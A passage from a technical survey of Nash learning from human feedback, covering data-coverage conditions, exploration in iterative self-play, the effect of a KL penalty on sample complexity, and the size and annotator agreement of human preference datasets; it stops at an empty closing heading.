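Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model should depend less than a reward model on which pairs were collected. With unlimited data, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often that pair appears. A reward model's scores summarise each response's results against many others, so they change with the mix of pairs. This argument applies only to pairs that appear at least sometimes, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data the preference model's accuracy for a given pair depends on how many comparisons were collected near it.

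Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well offline data from a reference policy π_ref cover another policy π. Their coverage coefficient is the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) over the responses a that π produces. If π always gives a response that π_ref gives 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100. With a Bradley–Terry reward, their algorithm χPO, which slightly modifies a popular method for training directly on comparisons, needs the data to cover only the policy it is supposed to match. They prove that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences.

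A small example shows why. Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B half the time each and practically never writes C. People are evenly split between A and B. The data then contain nothing about C, so the true margins could be any of these:

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Case 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Always playing A is a von Neumann winner in cases 1 and 3, and always playing B is one in cases 2 and 3, so in each case the data cover a winner with a coefficient of only 2. But the learner cannot tell the cases apart. If it plays a mixture w, its exploitability is w(B) in case 1, w(A) in case 2 and w(C) in case 3. These weights add to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more. Even with unlimited comparisons of A and B, the learner's exploitability is therefore at least 1/3 in one of the cases.

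If preferences came from a reward, a tie between A and B would mean that C has the same margin against both, which rules out cases 1 and 2. C might still be better than both, but χPO is only guaranteed to find a policy about as good as those the data cover. Exploitability is stricter because it is measured against every challenger, including those missing from the data.

In case 1, adding comparisons of A with C would solve the problem by showing that A ties with both other responses. The learner could then play A without knowing anything about how B compares with C. Data that compare the winner with each of its challengers are therefore enough, even if they don't compare the challengers with one another. Huang and colleagues weaken this condition further for a self-play version of χPO, though that version still needs more than coverage of the winner alone.

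Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, turn this kind of coverage into a bound. Their offline algorithm keeps every candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, P̂. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case over all these candidates and all challengers. The coverage coefficient is

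C = max over challengers ρ and candidates P of (average of P − P̂ on pairs from π* and ρ)² / (average of (P − P̂)² on pairs in the data),

where π* is the equilibrium policy. It is large if two candidates can agree on the collected pairs and still disagree about how the winner does against some challenger. Their theorem includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but the bound does not depend on how strong the penalty is. When the penalty is negligible, the bound converts to

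n = 128·C·ln(|F|/δ)/ε²

labels for exploitability at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, this is about 215,000 labels. Now suppose only one in 5,000 collected pairs compares the winner with its strongest challenger, and the candidates can differ on that pair alone. Then C = 5,000 and the bound rises to about 1.1 billion.

Ye and colleagues expect coverage to be very poor for language models. They cite an RLHF run after which the trained model's responses were, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as they had been under the initial model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two models of the same family, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities two models assign to a response, so a value of 456 means these two rarely write the same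 text.

These figures don't measure C, which also depends on how much the candidates can disagree. If people judge summaries mainly by accuracy and length, comparisons of one model's summaries can predict preferences among another's, even if the two never produce the same sentence. The figures rule out useful guarantees that rest on probability ratios alone. It is unknown whether C is small for the preference models people actually train.

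### Collecting comparisons during training

A learner that can request new comparisons can improve its own coverage. In the online algorithm of Ye and colleagues, each round has three steps:

1. Fit a preference model to all the labels so far and compute the equilibrium of the modelled game. The equilibrium policy is the main agent.
2. Choose a second policy, the enhancer, whose margin against the main agent is the most uncertain given the data.
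3. Let both policies respond to a batch of prompts, and ask people to compare the responses.

In the example with three responses, if the main agent played A, the enhancer would play C, because the candidates differ most on that pair. The algorithm therefore collects the comparisons that the offline data lacked.

The bound replaces the coverage coefficient C with an eluder coefficient d, a close relative of the eluder dimension. About T = 2d rounds are enough if each has

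m = 72·T·ln(2T|F|/δ)/ε²

comparisons, with ε on the scale of margins and a negligible penalty as before. For d = 10, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons, or 59 million in all. At least one of the 20 main agents is then good enough, but the theorem does not identify it, so the learner needs further comparisons to choose among them.

Like the offline result, this theorem assumes that F contains the true preferences and that the learner can compute exact equilibria. A learner that uses a neural network cannot compute exact equilibria or find the most uncertain opponent, so Ye and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by self-play. For the enhancer, they sample four responses from the main agent and keep the winner of a small tournament. This finds strong responses, which are not necessarily the ones the model is most uncertain about.

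They tested this version on a model with 7 billion parameters, using labels from another language model rather than people. After three rounds, its responses beat those of a comparable offline method 78% of the time. The same model supplied the training labels and judged this comparison, but the online method was similarly ahead on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4, with a win rate of 17.7% against 9.4%. But the online method also received more feedback per prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing comparisons well from the benefit of having more of them.

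### Exploration in iterative self-play

Many current methods, such as iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), are simpler. INPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy, collects preference labels for them and updates the policy directly, without fitting a preference model or computing an equilibrium. Its only exploration comes from the randomness of that sampling.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this can fail badly. In their example, A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C, so always playing A is a von Neumann winner. The initial model almost always writes B, and writes A and C with probability exp(−1/(4β)) each, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. As long as every sampled response is B, the labels contain no information, so the policy does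 not need to change. It then stays close to "always B" and loses to A nearly every time.

With β = 0.01, A and C each have an initial probability of about 1 in 72 billion. Even after 900 million pairs, there is a 95% chance that neither has appeared. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to exp(1/(4β)), which is one divided by the initial probability of A. The penalty determines how rare a response can initially be and still belong in the equilibrium. When β is small, a high win rate is enough to outweigh a tiny initial probability. In this example, the equilibrium gives A a probability of about three quarters and C about a quarter.

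Their own algorithm, ENPO, adds an explorer to the same kind of self-play. In each round, the explorer looks for a policy whose responses would reveal the largest remaining disagreement between the current policy and some alternative, relative to what is already known from the data. The learner pairs the explorer's responses with those from an earlier policy and estimates how often each beats the current policy. Another term in the update keeps the new policy close to the previous one, so that exploration does not destabilise training.

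Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows as √T, up to logarithms, and depends only polynomially on 1/β when the policy class has a small eluder-type coefficient. This answers Lee and colleagues' open question of whether such direct updates can learn efficiently without an exact equilibrium solver. A second algorithm, BENPO, uses such a solver, and its regret grows only as log T, one of the fast rates that a penalty makes possible.

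These guarantees are still far from practical. Round t of ENPO uses on the order of t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. With β = 0.1 and the most favourable values of the other quantities, the bound on regret per round falls below 0.1 only after more than ten trillion rounds. At that β, the exponential factor that ENPO avoids is only about 12. The theorem also assumes a finite policy class that contains the equilibrium and nearly every exact update, which nobody can check for a language model. Finding the explorer requires a search over pairs of policies, and there is no exact method for doing this with networks.

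Nan and colleagues therefore tested DENPO, a simplified version that replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation, on the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All methods had three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs. In this benchmark, another language model judges the responses.

| | Default step size | Eight times the default |
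|---|---|---|
| INPO | 53.7% | 30.2% |
| DENPO | 52.0% | 58.3% |

The untrained model had a win rate of 34.8%. At the default step size, exploration did not help. With larger steps, INPO fell below the untrained model while DENPO continued to improve. The runs with larger steps also used a weaker penalty, and DENPO includes both the explorer and the stabilising term, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from exploration.

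INPO's result at the default step size also suggests that the worst case is not typical. β was 0.0025 in that run, and the example would require on the order of 10⁴³ pairs at that value, yet INPO raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. The initial model must already have written good responses to many prompts often enough for the method to find them. Because the training feedback came from a reward model, the preferences could not contain cycles, so the experiment did not test Nash learning on the cyclic preferences it was designed to handle.

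## How a KL penalty changes the amount of data needed

Nash learning usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model before training. With a fixed penalty weight τ, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the equilibrium can grow as 1/(τε) instead of 1/ε². But the penalised equilibrium is not a von Neumann winner. With K options and a uniform reference policy, an option may beat it by as much as τ·ln K. If τ is small enough to bring this margin down to ε, the penalty no longer reduces the number of comparisons needed.

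### The penalised game

Let M(π,ρ) be the expected margin of policy π over policy ρ. In the penalised game, the first player's payoff is

V_τ(π,ρ) = M(π,ρ) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref) + τ·KL(ρ‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the options a that π plays. It is zero if π equals the reference policy π_ref. If the reference is uniform over ten options, a policy that always plays the same option has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. At τ = 0.1 its penalty is therefore 0.23. A language model plays this game on every prompt, and its payoff is the average over prompts.

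The best reply to an opponent ρ multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(M(a,ρ)/τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". At equilibrium both players use the same policy π*, which is the best reply to itself. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, call it by its name in economics, the quantal response equilibrium.

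There is only one equilibrium policy. The game is still zero-sum, so if π and π′ were both equilibrium policies, each would be a best reply to π. But the formula gives exactly one best reply to any opponent, so π and π′ must be the same.

Some papers define the game with win probabilities and weight the penalty by 1/η, which is equivalent to τ = 2/η when the game is defined with margins. The bounds below use margins.

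### Why the target no longer jumps

In the earlier three-option cycle with margins of 0.8, 0.8 and b, the von Neumann winner jumps when b changes sign. The penalised equilibrium with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference hardly moves:

| Margin b | Von Neumann winner (options 1, 2, 3) | Penalised equilibrium (options 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49.4%, 1.2%, 49.4% | 61.3%, 4.9%, 33.8% |
| −0.02 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 65.0%, 3.3%, 31.7% |

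Every option now has a positive probability, so the learner no longer has to find out which options belong to the support.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove a general limit on how far the equilibrium can move. Suppose a learner estimates the margins and computes the equilibrium π̂ of the estimated game. Let E be the largest error in any option's estimated margin against π*, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in π̂ and π*. Then

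D ≤ E/τ.

To prove this, take logarithms of the equilibrium equations for π̂ and π* and subtract one from the other. Then multiply each option's line by d(a) = π̂(a) − π*(a) and add up the lines:

τ·Σ d(a)·[ln π̂(a) − ln π*(a)] = Σ d(a)·[M̂(a,π̂) − M(a,π*)].

Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that the left side is at least τD². On the right side, π̂ equals π* plus d, and the estimated margin of d against itself is zero by skew-symmetry. The remaining term, Σ d(a)·[M̂(a,π*) − M(a,π*)], is at most E·D. Dividing both sides by τD gives the result.

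A small error in the margins therefore causes a small change in the policy. The bound on this change necessarily becomes useless as τ approaches zero, because a small error can change the unpenalised winner abruptly.

### Where the faster rate comes from

The KL penalty makes a player's payoff a curved function of its own probabilities. Near the maximum, halving the distance to it reduces the loss in payoff by about a factor of four. Without the penalty, the payoff is a linear function of those probabilities.

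Define the penalised gap of π̂ as the most that any opponent can gain against it in the penalised game. The strongest opponent plays the best reply π⁺, and its gain is exactly τ·KL(π̂‖π⁺). Both policies have the exponential form above, but π̂ uses the estimated margins against π̂ and π⁺ uses the true ones. If none of these estimates is off by more than e, the exponents differ by at most e/τ. The KL divergence between two policies of this form is at most half the square of that difference, so

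penalised gap ≤ τ·½·(e/τ)² = e²/(2τ).

The argument from the unpenalised game still applies, so the gap is also at most e. The squared bound is smaller than e when e is below 2τ. For example, if τ = 0.1 and e = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.002.

With ten options again, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a learner that estimates every pair needs about 6.7 million duels to guarantee an exploitability of at most ε. To guarantee a penalised gap of at most ε at τ = 0.1, it needs about 337,000 duels, because it can tolerate errors of √(2τε), or about 0.045. In general, the number of duels falls by a factor of 2τ/ε.

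### Comparisons collected during training

Papers on online learning usually bound the penalised regret, the sum of the penalised gaps of the learner's policies over T rounds. This sum is of order √T if the gaps shrink as 1/√t, and of order ln T if they shrink as 1/t. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the logarithmic rate for a single learner that earns rewards. Two other papers from 2025 extended this result to games.

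The method in one of them, *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* by Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), assumes that the margin is a linear function of d known features of a pair. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. Fit the margins by least squares and compute the penalised equilibrium of the fitted game.
2. For each player, add a bonus to the margins that are still uncertain and compute the best reply to the other player's equilibrium policy.
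3. Play each of these best replies against the equilibrium policy and record the two results.

The bonuses shrink roughly as 1/√t. In the unpenalised analysis the regret grows with the sum of the bonuses, whereas here it grows with the sum of their squares, divided by τ. The regret is at most of order d²·ln²T/τ, and a separate guarantee of order d·√T holds for any τ, including zero. The number of samples is therefore of order

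min{d²/ε², d²/(τε)},

up to logarithms. With K unrelated options, d is of order K², so the method is inefficient without useful features.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use no bonuses in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner draws one response from the current equilibrium policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a comparison, refits the preference model by maximum likelihood and computes the new equilibrium. This works because the penalty keeps every response's probability between exp(−2/τ) and exp(2/τ) times its reference value. The learner therefore keeps some chance of drawing every response the reference policy can draw, and data from the reference policy always cover the equilibrium to some extent.

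The regret grows only logarithmically in T, but the bound has a factor exponential in 1/τ. At τ = 1, the probability of a response can change by a factor of up to 7.4. At τ = 0.1, that factor can reach 485 million, the same difficulty as in the INPO example.

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on simulated problems with six options. It did about as well as methods that explore deliberately, with slightly higher regret in long runs. They used η = 1 (τ = 2 on the scale of margins), a penalty so strong that no probability can change by more than a factor of 2.7. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about weak penalties, where the bound is worst.

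Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor for their bilinear preference model by drawing the second response from an exploration policy. With d features per response and λ for how well that policy covers the feature space, the penalised regret of the equilibrium policies is at most of order

min{d⁴·ln²T/(τλ), d²·√(T/λ)·ln T}.

The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so the faster rate is not specific to KL divergence. With 50 features, λ = 1/50 and τ = 0.1, the first bound becomes smaller than the other only after about 31 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that point, both bounds give an average regret of 0.1 per round, which equals τ.

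### Comparisons collected beforehand

Wu and colleagues also prove an offline result with explicit constants. Let N be the number of candidate preference models, one of which must be exactly right, and let C measure how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. On the scale of margins, their theorem requires

(32/τ)·[exp(4/τ) + (16/τ²)·exp(16/τ)]·C·ln(N/δ)/ε

labels. For a million candidates, τ = 1, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 765 billion. The offline bound of Ye and colleagues in the last section gives 215,000 labels for the same values, although it grows as 1/ε² and uses a different coverage coefficient. At τ = 1, the faster rate would give the smaller number only for ε below about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

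Zhang and colleagues replace the exponential with a cube. Their learner fits the margins by least squares and plays the penalised equilibrium of the fitted game. Earlier offline methods had deliberately underestimated the payoffs of rarely observed options, and this one does not need to. If the data cover comparisons of the equilibrium policy with every challenger, the number of labels needed is of order

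(1/τ + 1/τ³)·C·ln(N/δ)/ε,

where C is now the coefficient for that kind of coverage.

The bound depends on τ³ because the data cover comparisons with π*, while the learner plays π̂. The two policies can differ by E/τ, so errors of order E in the margins against π* can become errors of order E + E/τ in the margins against π̂. Squaring this and dividing by τ gives terms up to E²/τ³. With constants set to 1, the bound is smaller than one of order 1/ε² only if the tolerance ε is below about τ³, which is 0.001 when τ = 0.1.

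Self-play on the fitted model can replace the exact equilibrium. After R iterations, it adds an error of order 1/(τ·√R), and running more iterations requires no new labels. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies the offline problem in games with several steps.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one of the candidate models is exactly right. It studies a single learner with rewards, and its regret bounds include an extra term for the model's error. The squared bound gives a sense of how large this term could be in a game. If the fitted margins stay off by 0.1 no matter how much data the learner collects, the gap can stay as high as 0.05 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, it can stay as high as 0.1, and the penalty no longer helps.

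### How much the penalised equilibrium can lose by

All these bounds concern the penalised gap. To find the ordinary exploitability of π*, suppose an opponent always plays option b. Since π* is an equilibrium policy, this opponent gains nothing in the penalised game:

M(b,π*) − τ·ln(1/π_ref(b)) + τ·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ 0.

KL divergence is never negative, so

M(b,π*) ≤ τ·ln(1/π_ref(b)).

If the reference policy is uniform over K options, so that π_ref(b) = 1/K, the exploitability of π* is at most τ·ln K. For a learned policy, the bound is τ·ln K plus the policy's penalised gap.

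In the three-option example with τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.11 and the actual exploitability is about 0.03. The limit can be much closer to the actual value when there are many options. Suppose option c beats 999 others by 0.069, the others all tie, and τ = 0.01. The penalty for putting most of the probability on c outweighs the gain, so π* puts only about half there. The exploitability of π* is therefore about 0.035, half of the limit of 0.069.

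This is the hard example behind the K/ε² lower bound, with 2ε = 0.069. In this example, an ε-approximate winner must give c at least half of the probability, and the penalised equilibrium does so only if τ is at most 2ε/ln(K−1). A guarantee for every preference matrix therefore requires τ of order ε/ln K or smaller.

### Removing the bias removes the gain

With τ = ε/ln K and a penalised gap of ε, the exploitability is at most 2ε. The table shows each bound with this τ substituted, omitting constants and most logarithms.

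| Method | Comparisons for a penalised gap of ε | With τ = ε/ln K |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating every pair | K²/(τε) | K²·ln K/ε² |
| Nayak and colleagues | d²/(τε) | d²·ln K/ε² |
| Lee and colleagues | d⁴/(λτε) | d⁴·ln K/(λε²) |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline | C·(1/τ + 1/τ³)/ε | C·(ln K)³/ε⁴ |
| Wu and colleagues, offline | C·exp(16/τ)/(τ³ε) | C·K^(16/ε)·(ln K)³/ε⁴ |

None of them still improves on 1/ε². Nayak and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each have a guarantee that does not depend on τ, and it is now the better one, so the penalty neither helps nor hurts. The offline bounds become worse than 1/ε². For ten options and ε = 0.1, the last one contains a factor of 10¹⁶⁰.

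The constants make the penalty even less attractive when the learner estimates every pair. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 for ten options takes about 311,000 duels with the penalty, compared with 67,500 without it. The larger figure uses the best split of the 0.1, which is 0.05 for the bias and 0.05 for the penalised gap.

A better analysis could not change this conclusion for unrestricted preferences. A learner that reached a penalised gap of ε at τ = ε/ln K would have found a 2ε-approximate winner, so the K/ε² lower bound would apply.

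The same limit appears in the simpler problem of a single learner with K options and numerical rewards. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. With a penalty of weight τ, the penalised regret over T rounds is of order K/τ for strong penalties and √(KT) for weak ones. The change occurs at τ = √(K/T), where the regret per round is also of order τ. The faster rate therefore helps only when the tolerance is smaller than τ, but the tolerance must be at least τ·ln K to cover the bias from the penalty.

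The penalties used in practice can be very weak. In the INPO experiment described in the last section, the weight was 0.0025, or 0.005 after converting from win probabilities to margins. With τ = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, 1/(τε) is 2,000, while 1/ε² is 100.

### Which target to prefer

A learner can reach a small penalised gap without learning anything. At τ = 5, the reference policy has a penalised gap of at most 1/(2τ) = 0.1, so reaching ε = 0.1 requires no duels, even if some option beats the reference policy every time. Ji and colleagues similarly point out that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may have poor ordinary regret.

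There are still good reasons to want the penalised equilibrium. One is its guarantee against opponents that stay close to the reference policy. The argument about a single option b also applies to any opponent policy ρ and gives

M(ρ,π*) ≤ τ·KL(ρ‖π_ref).

Suppose an opponent draws 64 responses from the reference policy and submits one of them, chosen by any rule. No response is then more than 64 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the opponent's KL divergence from that policy is at most ln 64, or about 4.2. At τ = 0.01, the opponent's margin over π* is at most 0.042, so it wins at most 52.1% of the time. The guarantee is weak only against responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

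A fitted preference model is also least reliable for those responses. Lee and colleagues note that training on an observed preference without a penalty often produces less varied responses and text that exploits errors in the model. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference, which limits how much weight such responses can get. It also makes training more reproducible, because two teams with slightly different comparisons will get similar equilibrium policies, as long as τ is not too small.

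The drawback of the KL penalty is that the target depends on the reference policy as well as on people's preferences. If options A and B tie, the penalised equilibrium with a uniform reference plays each half the time. Adding three exact copies of B raises B's total share to 80%. Copies don't cause this problem for the von Neumann winner, or for the penalised equilibrium if the reference policy divides B's original probability among B and its copies. A more serious problem arises when the reference policy gives the best response very little probability. With τ = 0.01 and a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ for that response, the bound on its margin over π* is 1, so it might beat π* every time.

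Horwitz and colleagues object to both targets because they count only average wins. A response that half of users love and half hate can have the same average margin as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average over opponents' responses with a risk-averse measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes, and keep the KL penalty. The resulting game still has a unique equilibrium, and they prove that the error from n offline comparisons shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithms and constants that grow with risk aversion.

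## What the bounds imply for human comparison datasets

Open datasets of human comparisons contain from about ten thousand to a few hundred thousand comparisons, usually with only a few labels per pair. This is enough to measure a finished policy against a short list of rivals, but rarely enough for a guarantee against every rival. Under one of the most favourable earlier bounds, Ye and colleagues' offline method needs 215,000 labels, assuming ideal coverage and only a million candidate preference models. The largest human dataset in the table below is about that size. Identifying the exact equilibrium is even harder, since a margin of 0.02 can require 15,000 duels on a single pair.

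### Where the labels come from

Munos and colleagues fitted their preference model to human comparisons. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trained a Nash-MD policy as a baseline for their own method, using HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) tests a Nash learning algorithm on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 83,000 entries according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025).

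Other experiments get their labels from reward models. Nan and colleagues did this in all three rounds of the experiment described earlier, and Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did it in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* to avoid the cost of human annotation. But a single reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Wu, Huang and colleagues also trained several policies together with different reward models, but each policy still learned from only one.

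Recent open datasets vary just as much. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had several people compare each pair of responses, with specialists for science, programming and languages other than English. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset from people in five countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had language models turn 2,000 people's answers to a values survey into prompts with a preferred and a rejected response.

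| Dataset | Size | Labels per pair | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Munos and colleagues) | 92,820 comparisons | One recorded winner | People |
| HelpSteer2 (Pásztor and colleagues) | 11,826 dialogues | Several ratings per response | People |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (*EGPO*) | About 83,000 comparisons | One each for helpfulness and harmlessness | People |
| UltraFeedback prompts (Nan and colleagues) | 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds | One score per response | Reward model |
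| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | 3 to 5, of which 3 count | People |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | People |
| PLURAL | About 500,000 comparisons | None from people | Language models |

Developers often combine such datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) combines eight, with about 796,000 pairs in total. People, including Reddit users, supplied the labels for about 273,000 of these pairs. GPT-4 labelled the 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

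A synthetic dataset can have many more comparisons than independent votes. PLURAL, for example, has about 250 comparisons for every person surveyed, all derived from that person's answers. Converting the answers into comparisons also loses some information. A classifier that predicted which of five countries a respondent came from was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic comparisons.

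### How common near ties are

Agreement between people gives a rough idea of how large the margins are. If two people label a pair with margin m independently, both choose the first response with probability ((1 + m)/2)² and both choose the second with probability ((1 − m)/2)². They therefore agree with probability

(1 + m²)/2.

If the agreement rate over many pairs is A, the average squared margin is 2A − 1. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60% to 75% it cites for comparison. An agreement rate of 80% corresponds to a root-mean-square margin of 0.77, and rates of 60% and 75% correspond to 0.45 and 0.71.

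However, an average agreement rate doesn't show how many pairs are near ties. Two people would agree 80% of the time if every pair had a margin of 0.77, but also if people were unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 40%.

HelpSteer3-Preference has a higher agreement score, a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after filtering the labels. Annotators rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and removed the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points.

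This filter can make a perfect tie look unanimous. Suppose each of five annotators gives a rating of −2 or 2 with equal probability. At least three must give the same rating, so the three ratings the filter keeps always agree. With only three annotators, the filter removes every pair on which they disagree. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence that near ties are rare.

Near ties appear to be common in some of the data. In the multilingual part of the dataset and in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, the most common overall rating was close to zero. In the other parts, ratings clustered around −2 and 2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied the annotators for those other parts may have trained them to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so responses to them differed less in quality.

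Individual annotators are also inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator in PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be genuine, because the prompts were similar but not identical.

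Language models agree with one another more often than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP*. Models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that people's margins are large. If people are evenly split on a pair and every model prefers the longer response, the models' labels make a tie look like a clear win.

Near ties between whole policies are common too. When Munos and colleagues compared their 14 policies, the estimated margin was below 0.05 in 15 of the 91 pairs. With 2,000 verdicts per pair, the statistical error is also about 0.05. Public arenas, where visitors vote between two anonymous models, usually publish ratings on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. A 10-point gap on the Elo scale means a win rate of 51.4%, or a margin of 0.03, and the majority rule needs about 7,200 votes to identify the better model with 95% confidence.

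### Discarding close comparisons

Many methods remove near ties before training or evaluation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues exclude pairs with an overall rating of zero from reward model training. Nan and colleagues trained INPO on only the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest differences in reward. A preference model fitted to such data can still learn which response usually wins, but has little chance to learn the small margins that a mixed winner may depend on.

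The treatment of close comparisons also changes reported win rates. A language model acting as judge may choose a different response when it sees the same two in the opposite order. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* excludes these cases, while Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, count them as draws. Suppose the judge changes its choice on 40% of prompts and a policy wins 60% of the rest. Its win rate is 60% if the inconsistent cases are excluded and 56% if they count as draws, so its margin (win rate minus loss rate) drops from 0.2 to 0.12.

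### What one label per pair reveals

If a label is +1 when the first response wins and −1 when it loses, its average value is the margin, but a single label has magnitude 1 whether the pair is a near tie or a certain win. If a dataset has one label per pair and the first response wins 60% of the labels, every pair might have a margin of 0.2, or everyone might prefer the first response in 60% of the pairs and the second in the other 40%. Adding more pairs with one label each cannot distinguish these possibilities unless some feature of the responses predicts which one wins.

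A second, independent label on each pair makes it possible to estimate the average squared margin, because the product of a pair's two labels equals the square of its margin, m², on average. About 3,000 pairs with two labels each are enough to estimate this average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Learning the margin of a particular pair takes far more than two labels. If ten people vote 7 to 3 for a response, the exact 95% confidence interval for its margin still runs from −0.30 to 0.87.

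Few datasets have that many votes per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs the share of people who prefer each response, but most comparisons in one of its datasets had a single labeller, so it kept only the small part with at least two. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates these shares with fitted models instead, and has to correct for the models' possible overconfidence.

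Publishing only averages causes a similar loss, because two responses can have the same mean score whether everyone finds them equally good or people disagree strongly about which is better. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that HelpSteer2 at first contained only the mean of several people's scores. A later update added the individual annotations.

When comparing two policies with a fixed number of labels, though, it is best to label each pair once. The goal is to estimate the average margin over prompts, and a label on a new prompt adds more information than another label on an old one. Suppose two policies tie overall, but their responses to a typical prompt have a margin of 0.77 in one direction or the other. One label on each of 1,000 prompts then estimates the policies' overall margin as accurately as five labels on each of 680 prompts, which requires 3,400 labels.

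### Checking a policy against 20 rivals

Suppose a developer wants to know whether any of 20 rival policies beats its finished policy. For each rival, people compare the two policies' responses to n random prompts, with one label per prompt. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed margin understates the rival's true margin by more than 0.05 with probability at most exp(−n·0.05²/2). For 95% confidence over all 20 rivals, the developer needs

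20·exp(−n·0.05²/2) ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≥ 800·ln(400), or about 4,800 comparisons per rival and 96,000 in all. If the developer also wants to rule out overestimates of more than 0.05, the numbers rise to about 5,350 and 107,000.

This is slightly more than the training set of Munos and colleagues, more than twice the number of pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, and about 41% of Community Alignment. The developer can't simply reuse those comparisons, because they don't include the new policy's responses.

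Testing in stages would take fewer comparisons. If 19 of the rivals lose by 0.4, about 150 comparisons with each will usually rule out that rival winning by more than 0.05. The developer can then concentrate on the one close rival, for a total of roughly 8,000 comparisons.

Published evaluations are often much smaller. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and compares each policy with a single set of reference responses. If each prompt supplied one vote, the 95% error in a policy's margin would be about 0.07. Wu, Huang and colleagues report a win rate of 57.3% for their method there and 56.1% for INPO, a difference of only 0.024 in margin. Using the same prompts for both policies reduces the error in that difference, but the lead is still weak evidence. The method's lead over INPO was larger on Arena-Hard, at 52.3% against 48.0%.

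Large numbers of comparisons can take a lot of computation even when a model is the judge. *EGPO* produced 60 policy versions, ten for each of six algorithms. To save computation, it first compared each version with the initial policy, then selected two per algorithm for the full set of pairwise comparisons. A policy that does well against the initial one may still lose to another trained policy, so this selection could miss the least exploitable version.

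### Why a list of rivals is not enough

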